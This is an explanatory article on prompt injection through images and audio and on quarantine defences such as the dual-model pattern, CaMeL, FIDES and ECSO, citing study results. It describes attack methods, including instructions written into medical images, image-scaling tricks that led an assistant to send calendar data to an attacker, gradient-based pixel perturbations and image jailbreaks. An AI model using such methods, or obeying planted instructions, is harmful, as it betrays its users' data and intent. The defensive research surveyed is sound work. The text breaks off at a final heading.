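# Keeping images and audio out of a language model's reasoning context: quarantine designs and their limits

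## How images and audio reach a language model, and why they are a security problem

Many systems built on large language models now accept photographs, screenshots, recordings and video as well as typed text. The models behind them are called multimodal. Some of these systems also send mail, fill in forms and click through web pages for their users. Anything in the model's input can then affect what the system does, and much of that input comes from strangers.

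One response is to divide the work between two models. The planner decides which actions to take, and images and audio are kept out of its reasoning context, which is everything in its input when it reasons or chooses an action. A second model, the perception model, processes the images and audio. It cannot use tools or take actions, and it returns only a restricted result. Designers quarantine it because it handles untrusted input, meaning content that someone other than the user or developer may have written or altered.

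### From pixels to tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. It then computes only with vectors, so it can process an image alongside text if the image is first converted into vectors of the same kind.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe the recipe that the open multimodal models of the time shared:

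1. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors. LLaVA, an open model that turns up in many attack studies, borrows its encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. The encoder cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each patch.
2. A projection converts those vectors into the form of word tokens. In LLaVA the projection is a single linear layer. MiniGPT-4, another open model, uses a larger module that condenses a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 32 tokens.
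3. The system places these visual tokens in the same sequence as the words, often between markers that show where the image begins and ends.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, write the whole process in one line:

*y* = M([W · E(*i*), *t*])

Here *i* is the image, *t* the text, E the encoder, W the projection, M the language model and *y* the answer. The square brackets join the two inputs end to end. The formula doesn't record who supplied *i* or who wrote *t*. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's picture are all in one sequence, and the model computes each new word from all of it. The markers around the image identify it as an image but don't indicate how much authority its contents should have.

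Some models, such as Google DeepMind's Flamingo, feed the image vectors to the language model through extra "cross-attention" layers instead of as tokens. The image still influences every word of the answer, so the security problem is the same. Audio reaches the language model the same way, through an encoder that works on stretches of sound instead of image patches, unless the system transcribes speech first and passes on only the transcript.

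### Attacks through a picture

In the simplest attack, which requires no mathematics, someone writes an instruction into an image and the model follows it. This is a form of prompt injection, an attempt to redirect what a model does for its user by planting instructions in content the model reads.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and stained tissue slides. The researchers asked four models to describe the images, then added an instruction to name the organ but state that it looks healthy. They put the instruction in the typed prompt, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. In some versions the lettering was tiny or so faint that a human observer would not readily notice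 it. They counted 594 attacks in all.

| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate is roughly the rise in the miss rate, so it leaves out lesions that the model would have missed anyway. It also pools typed injections with injections in images, so the 67% is not the success rate for writing on an image alone. Faint lettering worked about as well as bold lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much worse than bold lettering on the two Claude models.

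Clusmann and colleagues also tried using a second copy of the model as a supervisor, told to check the image for malicious content and correct the first answer if necessary. This did not help for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The result matters for any design that relies on a second model for protection, because the supervisor received the same image, including the injected line, and so was exposed to the same attack.

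All four of those models date from 2024. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, laid misleading text over surgical video. Gemini 2.5 Pro held up best of the four models tested, but its accuracy still fell from 0.80 to 0.50 when the text stayed on screen for the whole clip. Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 0.70 to 0.16. In one part of the study the overlay read "No bleeding detected", a false statement that contains no instruction. The models' errors began in their intermediate judgements of how the blood flowed and how much there was. A filter that looks for commands could easily let such a caption through.

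A user who inspects an image before uploading it may still not know what the model will receive, because many services shrink large images to save computation. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits built images that look harmless at full size but show legible instructions once shrunk. In the main demonstration, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which was connected to the automation service Zapier. The assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address without asking for confirmation, because the default configuration for the Zapier connection approved every tool call automatically. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the agent service Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, which shows the user the full-size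 image while the model receives the small one.

Trail of Bits advises services to limit upload sizes instead of shrinking images, and to show users a preview of exactly what the model will receive. It has more confidence in designing systems so that text inside an image can never start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit consent. That recommendation would still apply if every scaling bug were fixed, because other steps also alter inputs before they reach the model. The abstract of the company's talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025) lists audio transformations as another way to inject prompts.

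An adversarial perturbation is a set of small changes to pixels or sound, containing no words, that an attacker computes to make the model give a chosen output. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo, an open copy of Flamingo, to try to make it caption ordinary photographs "Please reset your password". A colour value in a digital image usually runs from 0 to 255. When each value could move by at most one step, which is hardly visible, the exact caption appeared for 52% of the images. With four steps, it appeared for all of them. A longer caption, a false claim about vaccine side effects, appeared for 4% at one step and 84% at four.

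Users can also use images to jailbreak a chat model, which means getting past its training to refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues moved the harmful part of a request from the text into an image, and added further images that strengthened the effect. LLaVA-1.5 then gave harmful answers in 90% of cases, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision did so in 72%.

In preliminary tests by Li and colleagues, adding a blank image to a harmful typed request raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers from 26% to 54%, and Gemini Pro Vision's from zero to 23%. GPT-4V showed no such effect (4.8% without the image, 3.9% with it). The researchers suspect that teaching a language model to handle images undoes some of its earlier safety training, because models whose language component changed more during this stage refused less often. GPT-4V's result suggests that developers can avoid much of this damage.

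### Why pixels give an attacker more room than words

To see where the perturbations come from, suppose that the attacker wants the model to produce a text *y* when it receives the image *x*. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes

−Σ log p(*yₗ* | *y₍<ₗ₎*, *x* + δ)

as small as possible, while no entry of δ exceeds a limit ε. The sum runs over the tokens of *y*, and it shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write them one after another. Every operation between the pixels and those probabilities is differentiable. The attacker can therefore compute a gradient, which gives for each colour value the direction of change that makes *y* more likely, then move all the values a little in that direction and repeat. Schlarmann and Hein used 500 rounds for the percentages above.

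Text can't be changed in tiny steps the way an image can, because tokens are discrete, so an attacker who works in text has to try substituting one token for another. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) ran image and text attacks with the same goal on the same model, and the text attack took about 12 times as much computation.

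They also compared the sizes of the two search spaces. A picture that fills 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4 has about 10^362,507 possible forms, while 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary have 10^128 possible combinations. The attacker benefits from having 150,528 separate values to adjust (three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels) and a gradient for each. The number of possible pictures proves little by itself, since nearly all of them are noise.

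Carlini and colleagues also found that image attacks succeed far more often than text attacks. Using 30 tokens of text, the best text attacks published at the time made Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training, produce chosen toxic words in at most 8% of cases. Image attacks on multimodal models, several of them built on Vicuna, succeeded every time.

Images made attacks easier, but models that accept only text have the same underlying weakness. To show that failed text attacks don't prove a model safe, Carlini and colleagues set up test cases in which they knew, from brute-force search, that a working text existed. The stronger of the two text attacks found one in only 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The low success rates against Vicuna therefore reflected the limits of the search methods more than the safety of the model. The paper, from June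 2023, conjectured that better text attacks would work, and a survey from that September, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), describes a potent one that combines gradients with greedy search.

### What the attacker knows

Gradients are available only to someone who has the model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) adds a grey-box attacker, who has access to some of the parts. Grey-box access is common in practice because companies may build proprietary systems around image encoders that anyone can download. An attacker can also compute a perturbation on open models and try it on a closed one. The paper cites a 2023 case in which images prepared this way misled Google's Bard.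 Injections in readable text don't require gradients, and both the oncology study and the calendar theft were black-box attacks.

Papers from 2023 broadly agreed that images were the weak point of multimodal models, because an image has many continuous values, and that a decade of research on image classifiers had produced no dependable defence. The 2026 literature has not overturned that view. Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. They attribute the imbalance to where researchers have looked and do not infer that audio is safer. They say similar attacks keep succeeding on different models because the models share weaknesses: encoders inherit flaws from the systems they came from, and models fail to distinguish an instruction from content that contains one. They also report that many defences suit one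 class of attack and may not work against others.

Defences against perturbations have improved. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, replaced LLaVA's standard encoder with encoders already trained on attacked images at very large scale. Under strong attack, accuracy in answering questions about pictures rose by 11.7% on average over earlier hardened encoders. Randomly altering the image just before the model processes it also helped ordinary models a great deal. Malik and colleagues call that second test black-box, but their attacker has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of the random alterations. An attacker who knew about them could prepare for them, and Jain and colleagues warn that defences of this type usually give only partial protection once attackers adapt. The experiments also used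 an open model with 7 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the large commercial models of 2026.

### Who attacks whom

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. In the first, a malicious user tries to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. This user controls the whole conversation and doesn't need to hide anything. In the second, the user is honest and is the victim. They give the model a task that involves a third party's content, in which the third party has planted something. The third party controls only the planted content and often has to keep it inconspicuous.

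Li and colleagues hid harmful requests in pictures, and Qi and colleagues optimised an image until it made a model comply with many different harmful requests. In both attacks, the malicious user supplies the image. In the cases of the falsified cancer images, the forced password caption and the calendar theft, the attacker is a third party. The same technique can serve either kind of attacker, so the percentages are easy to misread. Qi and colleagues let each colour value move by up to 16 steps in their example, and in some runs set no limit at all. This suits a user who is jailbreaking a model and doesn't need to hide the changes. Someone who hopes to slip a doctored photograph past its recipient has to make much smaller changes, which is why Schlarmann and Hein chose limits of one and four steps.

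Quarantine mainly defends against third parties. It assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and the content is not. If the user is the attacker, the planner receives the harmful request directly, and keeping images away from it removes only one way to disguise that request.

### Keeping the image out

Jain and colleagues review defences that train a single model to treat outside content as data and never as instructions, for instance by putting data and instructions in separate channels. These defences improve resistance, but the content still enters the context the model uses to decide what to do, and the protection is only as good as the training. Quarantine instead changes how the system's components are connected. The best-known version is a dual-model design from 2023.

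The planner receives the user's request, determines which actions the request requires and what information it needs from the image, and sends a question to the perception model. The perception model receives the question and the image, and can only answer because it has no tools. Ordinary program code checks the form of the answer, then either passes the answer to the planner or uses it directly in the next action.

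Security then depends almost entirely on what the answer is allowed to contain. For example, a user might photograph a receipt and ask an assistant to enter the total in an expenses sheet, but someone might have printed a line on the receipt telling AI assistants to forward the user's mail.

- **Nothing readable.** The planner gets only a label that stands for the answer, and ordinary code writes the value into the sheet. The printed line has no path to the planner. The planner, for its part, cannot react to anything on the receipt, such as a total in a foreign currency.
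- **A typed output.** The answer must be a number, a yes or no, or one item from a fixed list, and the code rejects everything else. The planner can now choose its next step according to the answer. The printed line cannot fit through, but a deceived perception model can still return the wrong number or the wrong choice. A yes/no answer gives the attacker one bit to control, and a list of eight items gives three.
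- **Free text.** The perception model describes the receipt in its own words. The planner learns the most this way, and the description may repeat the printed line, or the perception model may follow it and write whatever the attacker wanted the planner to read.

Describing an image to the planner in free text may also give an instruction in the image more influence. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that several vision-language models give text more weight than images when the two conflict.

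## The dual-model design, from a 2023 proposal to CaMeL

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed the design in April 2023 in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He knew of no reliable way to stop language models from obeying instructions planted in their input, so he asked what sort of assistant people could responsibly build in the meantime. His design separates the planner, which he calls the privileged model, from a quarantined model that an attacker might take over at any moment. The two communicate through a controller, ordinary software that runs the planner's actions, calls the quarantined model and stores the results. The controller may pass typed outputs to the planner, but it never passes free text, only a name that refers to it.

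His worked example is a request to summarise the user's latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the planner.
2. The planner orders an action: fetch one email and store it as $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name. The planner never receives the text.
4. The planner orders a second action: run the quarantined model on the prompt "Summarize this: $VAR1".
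5. The controller puts the email's text in place of the name and sends the prompt to the quarantined model.
6. The quarantined model returns a summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
7. The planner orders the controller to show the user a short introduction followed by $VAR2, and the controller fills in the text on the screen.

Suppose the email contains an order to delete the user's whole mailbox. The order reaches a model only at step 5, and that model can't delete anything. The attacker can still corrupt the summary that the user will read. Willison describes a summary that persuades the user to copy a block of encoded private data and paste it into the attacker's website. Images are worse because the user doesn't have to do anything. To display an image, a device requests it from a web address, and the address can contain stolen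 data. The controller therefore has to restrict links and images to approved sites.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. He thought the usual alternative, asking the user to approve every action, would work even worse, since people soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

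### A safe plan with the wrong address

Two years later, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw that Willison had missed. Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025), introduced a system called CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning). Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

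The planner can work out all the steps from this request: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it. It leaves the extraction to the quarantined model because the notes are untrusted. If an attacker has added a line to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The controller stores that address as a variable, the planner uses the variable without access to its content, and the document goes to the attacker even though every step was in the plan.

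*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines a control-flow plan as a program that determines which tools an agent calls, and in what order, based on the values those calls return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can only do what such a plan allows, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Returned values can select between branches already in the plan, but they can't add new ones. In the case of Bob's document, control-flow integrity held. The attacker succeeded with a data-flow attack, which falsifies the values that pass through the plan without changing the plan itself.

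### How CaMeL checks the values

CaMeL keeps Willison's two models and replaces the step-by-step conversation between planner and controller with a complete program. The planner writes it in a restricted form of Python before any tool has run, with only the user's request and the tool descriptions to go on. For Bob's document, a simplified version might look like this:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
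address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's address", notes, type=Email)
title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob wants", notes, type=Text)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program one operation at a time and records how each value was produced. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two labels, or "capabilities", that CaMeL attaches to every value. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may read it. For example, a calendar entry's readers might be the user and the invited guests, and its description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels. In the program above, `address` comes from `notes`, so it carries the notes' label and counts as untrusted.

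Just before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for `send_email` could require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source, or that everyone who receives the attachment already be allowed to read it. Either requirement would stop the document from going to a stranger.

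The labels record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. If Bob's real address appears only in the meeting notes, it is as untrusted as the attacker's, and the system has to ask the user about both. The policies also have gaps. An attacker who changes `title` instead of `address` could cause Bob to receive the wrong file, and a policy that checks only recipients would allow this as long as Bob is allowed to read that file.

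Debenedetti and colleagues say in their paper that CaMeL does not solve prompt injection. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users who get too many approval requests will stop reading them. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still has trouble with similar policies, so he doubts that ordinary users can manage them. He nevertheless considered CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen, because it doesn't depend on a model recognising attacks. He also liked that the design can keep the user's documents from the company that hosts the planner. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine.

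CaMeL applies its policies while the program runs, so it may detect a forbidden step only after many others have finished. CaMeLoT (Nikolaou and colleagues, September 2026) checks the program before it starts. It converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that searches every possible path through those states for a violation. If the tool finds one, CaMeLoT sends the path back to the planner and asks for a repair. It can therefore enforce rules about a whole run, such as "never disconnect a computer from the network before someone has approved it", which are hard to write as checks on single calls. CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on its main benchmark. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check them then.

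The labels protect a value only while the interpreter can track it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinator obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator's program pasted the summary into a written request, and the messaging agent's planner received the whole request as if its user had written it. The planner then wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The system as a whole lacked control-flow integrity even though each agent had it. The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels attached to the data, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

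### What CaMeL costs

Most measurements of these systems use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or rescheduling a meeting, in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. Each of its 629 security tests combines a user's task with an attacker's instruction planted in the data that the tools return. Software then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it followed the attacker's instruction.

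Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Other groups who ran it found the same security but considerably lower utility. In *SecureClaw*'s (2026) comparison, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. The utility figure deserves some caution because it comes from the developers of a rival system, who had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test. Nikolaou and colleagues, whose work extends CaMeL, ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks.

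In that comparison, neither group gives a figure for the same model without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues provide a rough baseline by measuring undefended agents on the same tasks. GPT-4.1 completed 75% of them and GPT-5.5 completed 89%.

Policies caused roughly half of the failures that Nikolaou and colleagues report. In 17 cases, CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked the planner's program for breaking a policy, although there was no attack. CaMeL failed another nine tasks that CaMeLoT let through, mostly because of policies that CaMeL can check only at run time. In 22 other cases, the planner's program didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix.

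Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the policies off to measure how much the rest of the design lowers utility. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered utility by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Utility fell partly because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has received any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. CaMeL did reasonably well only after the researchers added a full description of the output format to every tool, as Debenedetti and colleagues had also done.

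The benefit is harder to measure with newer models. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, but none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe undefended. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and in large-scale tests where attackers adapted to their target, they broke every frontier model tested. CaMeL's control-flow guarantee doesn't depend on how clever the injected text is, which is the main argument for accepting its drawbacks when the model is strong.

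### FIDES: planning again after each step

In May 2025, Microsoft researchers published a less rigid design called FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). Its planner works without a complete program, choosing one action, receiving the result and then choosing the next, as an ordinary agent does. FIDES hides a result from the planner only if the result's label would make the planner's context less trusted than it already is.

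An integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The ordering T ⊑ U means that data may flow from trusted to untrusted but not back. Anything computed from two inputs *x* and *y* gets the combined label ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), which is U if either input is U. A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data, and combining two of these labels keeps only the people in both sets. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora another, then only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

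When a tool returns a value *v*, FIDES compares the value's label with the label of the planner's context, *c*. If ℓ(*v*) ⊑ ℓ(*c*), the planner receives the value itself. Otherwise it receives a variable name, as in Willison's design. For example, the planner might receive the date of a bank transaction but only a variable name for the description, which a stranger could have written.

Two policies then apply to tool calls. An action with real consequences may go ahead only if both the decision to take it and its arguments come from trusted data. A tool may send information only to people allowed to read all of it. Developers can loosen the first policy for particular arguments. For a messaging tool, they might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message. This rule would have protected Bob's document.

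A planner that can't read its results sometimes can't choose its next step. If a user asks the agent to check the last three emails and create a calendar entry if someone has proposed a meeting, the next step depends on what the emails contain. FIDES lets the planner query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to a typed output, in this case yes or no. When the planner reads the answer, it adds only one bit of information derived from a stranger's email to its context, which a policy can allow. If the answer is yes, a second quarantined query extracts the meeting details into a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar without reading it.

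Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over five runs.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

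Average utility, weighted by the number of tasks in each environment, falls from about 82% for the unprotected agent to about 52% for FIDES. In the travel environment, FIDES improved from 41% to 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model, mainly because o1 handled the variables better.

Without policies, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent and 21 on FIDES, because nothing stopped the FIDES planner from opening an untrusted variable and carrying on. With policies on, they found no genuine successes against either agent. CaMeL, by contrast, doesn't need policies for control-flow integrity because it finishes its plan before any untrusted data arrives. FIDES gets its flexibility by letting the planner decide again later, so it relies on the policy check at every consequential action.

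The labels in this experiment were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Companies that deploy such a system have no list of future attacks and would have to decide from general knowledge which sources to trust. Even with the policies in place, someone who can observe which tools an agent calls may infer something about the private data behind its choices.

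### Tasks that the design rules out

Many of the tasks that FIDES failed in the banking environment were ones it is supposed to fail. These tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the planner opens the file, the planner's context is untrusted, and the policy blocks most banking actions. If the planner doesn't open the file, it doesn't have the instructions it needs to do the task.

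*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives an example from outside banking. A user asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. The agent finds a forged guide, whose commands download and run the attacker's software. The forged guide doesn't need to contain anything that resembles an injection, such as an order to ignore the user, because the user has already told the agent to follow the guide. Any system that completes this task has to let a stranger's text decide which commands to run, which control-flow integrity forbids. A better planner doesn't help, because the information it needs is in the text it must not act on.

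How much this matters depends on how common such tasks are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan. Costa and colleagues class about 20 of the same tasks as dependent on data. The counts probably differ because a task can depend on data without requiring a new plan. If it has two possible outcomes, for example, a program can include a branch for each. A program can't do this for forged installation guides or unfamiliar checkout pages, because their possible outcomes aren't known in advance.

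Li, Wen and colleagues built a new benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. In each task, the agent also meets at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that it must log in first. Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%. With CaMeL, none of the three models completed any. No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but that result means little because the agents completed no tasks.

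The benchmark is small, and the researchers told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation. In practice, an agent could show the user the login notice and ask whether to continue. Even so, CaMeL's score of zero looks like a consequence of its fixed program, since it was the same for every model. The alternatives on the same benchmark completed more tasks but were less secure. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of the attacks on it succeeded.

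### What follows for general-purpose agents

A month after the FIDES paper, researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and other organisations drew a general conclusion from this work in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They recommend building agents for limited purposes instead, all on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Willison (2025) explains in a commentary with the same title that designers should assume an attacker controls everything a model produces once the attacker's words have entered its input.

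The paper describes six patterns, which differ in how much an agent can learn from the outside world. In the strictest, a customer-service agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. In a less strict pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A planted calendar entry can alter the text of that email but not its recipient. Willison's two models and CaMeL's program are more flexible versions of the same idea. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL would also let the planted entry alter the email.

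The later score of zero on the replanning benchmark fits their view. CaMeL can run many different programs, but its guarantee depends on refusing tasks it can't plan in advance. More capable models have reduced the number of tasks that CaMeL and FIDES fail because of poor planning, and may reduce it further, but they can't recover the tasks that the guarantee excludes.

### From text to images

All these experiments used text and typed tools, whose inputs and outputs have a fixed format. The conclusion of *AgentDojo* lists agents that process images as a possible extension that would "dramatically expand the range of possible tasks and attacks".

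The labels should work for images without modification, because they depend on where a value came from, not on what it contains. FIDES attaches a label when a tool reads the data, and CaMeL attaches one to the result of each function call. If a program has a perception model read the total from a photographed invoice, the total inherits the photograph's label, just as it would inherit an email's label if it came from an email. The same policy then applies when the program tries to pay it. An adversarial perturbation in the photograph could change the total but not its label, because no model is involved in assigning labels.

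Images lack the structure of emails, which arrive in separate fields. A system can therefore trust an email's sender address, if the mail server has verified it, while distrusting the body. A screenshot may show the user's own settings beside a stranger's advertisement, and without a dependable way to separate them, the system has to give the whole image the trust label of its least trustworthy part. CaMeL's planner also needs the format of each result before it writes its program. A developer can document that format once for an email tool, but predicting what will be on a screen is much harder.

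## Describing an image in words before reasoning about it

The simplest way to fit an image into a system built for text is to have a vision model describe it, so the model that does the reasoning receives words instead of pixels. This was the free-text option in the receipt example.

One group of researchers used image descriptions to try to restore refusals that chat models had lost when they gained image input. Two other groups used them to let strong text-only models answer questions about pictures. Their experiments show what a reasoning model can and can't do with a description alone, though none of the groups set out to build a quarantine.

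### ECSO: answering again without the image

In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from two observations about small open multimodal models. The first was that adding an irrelevant picture to a harmful question can make a model much less likely to answer harmlessly. Their test set, VLSafe, has 1,110 such pairs, and the questions make sense without the pictures. Four of the five models they tried gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the pictures, while all five did so nearly every time without them. Li and colleagues saw a weaker form of this effect when they added a blank image to harmful requests.

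The second observation was that the models could recognise harmful answers, including their own. Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them harmful, and asked the models to sort them. LLaVA-1.5-7B and another model, ShareGPT4V-7B, were right more than 95% of the time, with or without the image.

The method, ECSO (short for the paper's title), calls one model, *F*, up to four times. The image is *v* and the user's question is *x*. Every call after the first also includes a fixed prompt.

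1. The model answers as usual: *a₁* = F(*v*, *x*).
2. The model receives the image, the question and its own answer, and replies yes or no to whether the answer is harmful: *s* = F(*v*, *x*, *a₁*). If the reply is no, the user gets *a₁* and the procedure ends.
3. If the reply is yes, the model writes a caption with the question in mind: *c* = F(*v*, *x*).
4. The model answers again from the caption and the question, without the image: *a₂* = F(*c*, *x*). The prompt for this step asks for an answer that is "HARMLESS and ETHICAL".

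In one example, the image contains only the words "hack into someone's bank account", and the typed question asks how to perform the activity shown. The model first complies. It then writes a caption that repeats the phrase as ordinary text, and refuses when it reads the caption.

Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B, mPLUG-Owl2-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer-7B. Their main benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, puts most of the harmful content in the images and keeps the typed questions innocuous. They used eight of its 13 categories because even text-only models did poorly on the rest. GPT-4 labeled each answer as harmless or not, and people checked the labels. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B when the image showed the key words of the request as text. The first column covers the same requests typed without an image.

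| Category | Typed, no image | In an image, direct answer | In an image, with ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 94.9 | 22.7 | 96.9 |
| Hate speech | 93.9 | 56.4 | 87.7 |
| Malware | 47.7 | 31.8 | 86.4 |
| Physical harm | 71.5 | 40.3 | 88.9 |
| Economic harm | 97.5 | 86.9 | 97.5 |
| Fraud | 85.7 | 28.6 | 89.0 |
| Pornography | 88.1 | 76.2 | 88.1 |
| Privacy violations | 75.5 | 41.7 | 87.8 |
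| Average | 81.9 | 48.1 | 90.3 |

The paper gives 31.7% as the average for direct answers, but its eight rows average 48.1%, which is also consistent with the reported improvement of 42.2 points. Pictures of a harmful subject without any text in them were a much weaker attack. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmless answers to 85.0% of those requests without ECSO and 95.4% with it.

Removing the image can't explain all of the improvement. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmless answers to fewer than half of the malware requests when they came as plain text, yet ECSO reached 86.4%. Gou and colleagues attribute this extra safety to the words "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" in the last prompt. On VLSafe, ECSO raised the model's harmless rate by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. The rate was still 85.6% when the researchers put the image back into the last step, next to the caption. Most of the gain on that test came from retrying with a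 caption and an instruction to be ethical, and hiding the image added about six points. Hiding it mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the image contains the harmful part.

ECSO barely changed the models' scores on ordinary visual benchmarks, because step 2 raised a false alarm on at most 4.6% of harmless questions. In nearly every case the model was still answering from the image, so those scores are almost no evidence of how well a model answers from a caption.

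These early results come from models with about 7 billion parameters. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, put 313 harmful requests to five later models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of the models rarely complied, and adding an unrelated harmless picture made little difference, but images designed as attacks still raised compliance substantially. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, tested an older attack that writes the request into an image. It succeeded in 0.6% of cases against GPT-5 and 24.4% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. ECSO was meant to repair a general weakness in which adding any picture made refusals less likely. Newer models have therefore largely lost that weakness, but some are still vulnerable to harmful words inside a picture.

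### Why ECSO is not a quarantine

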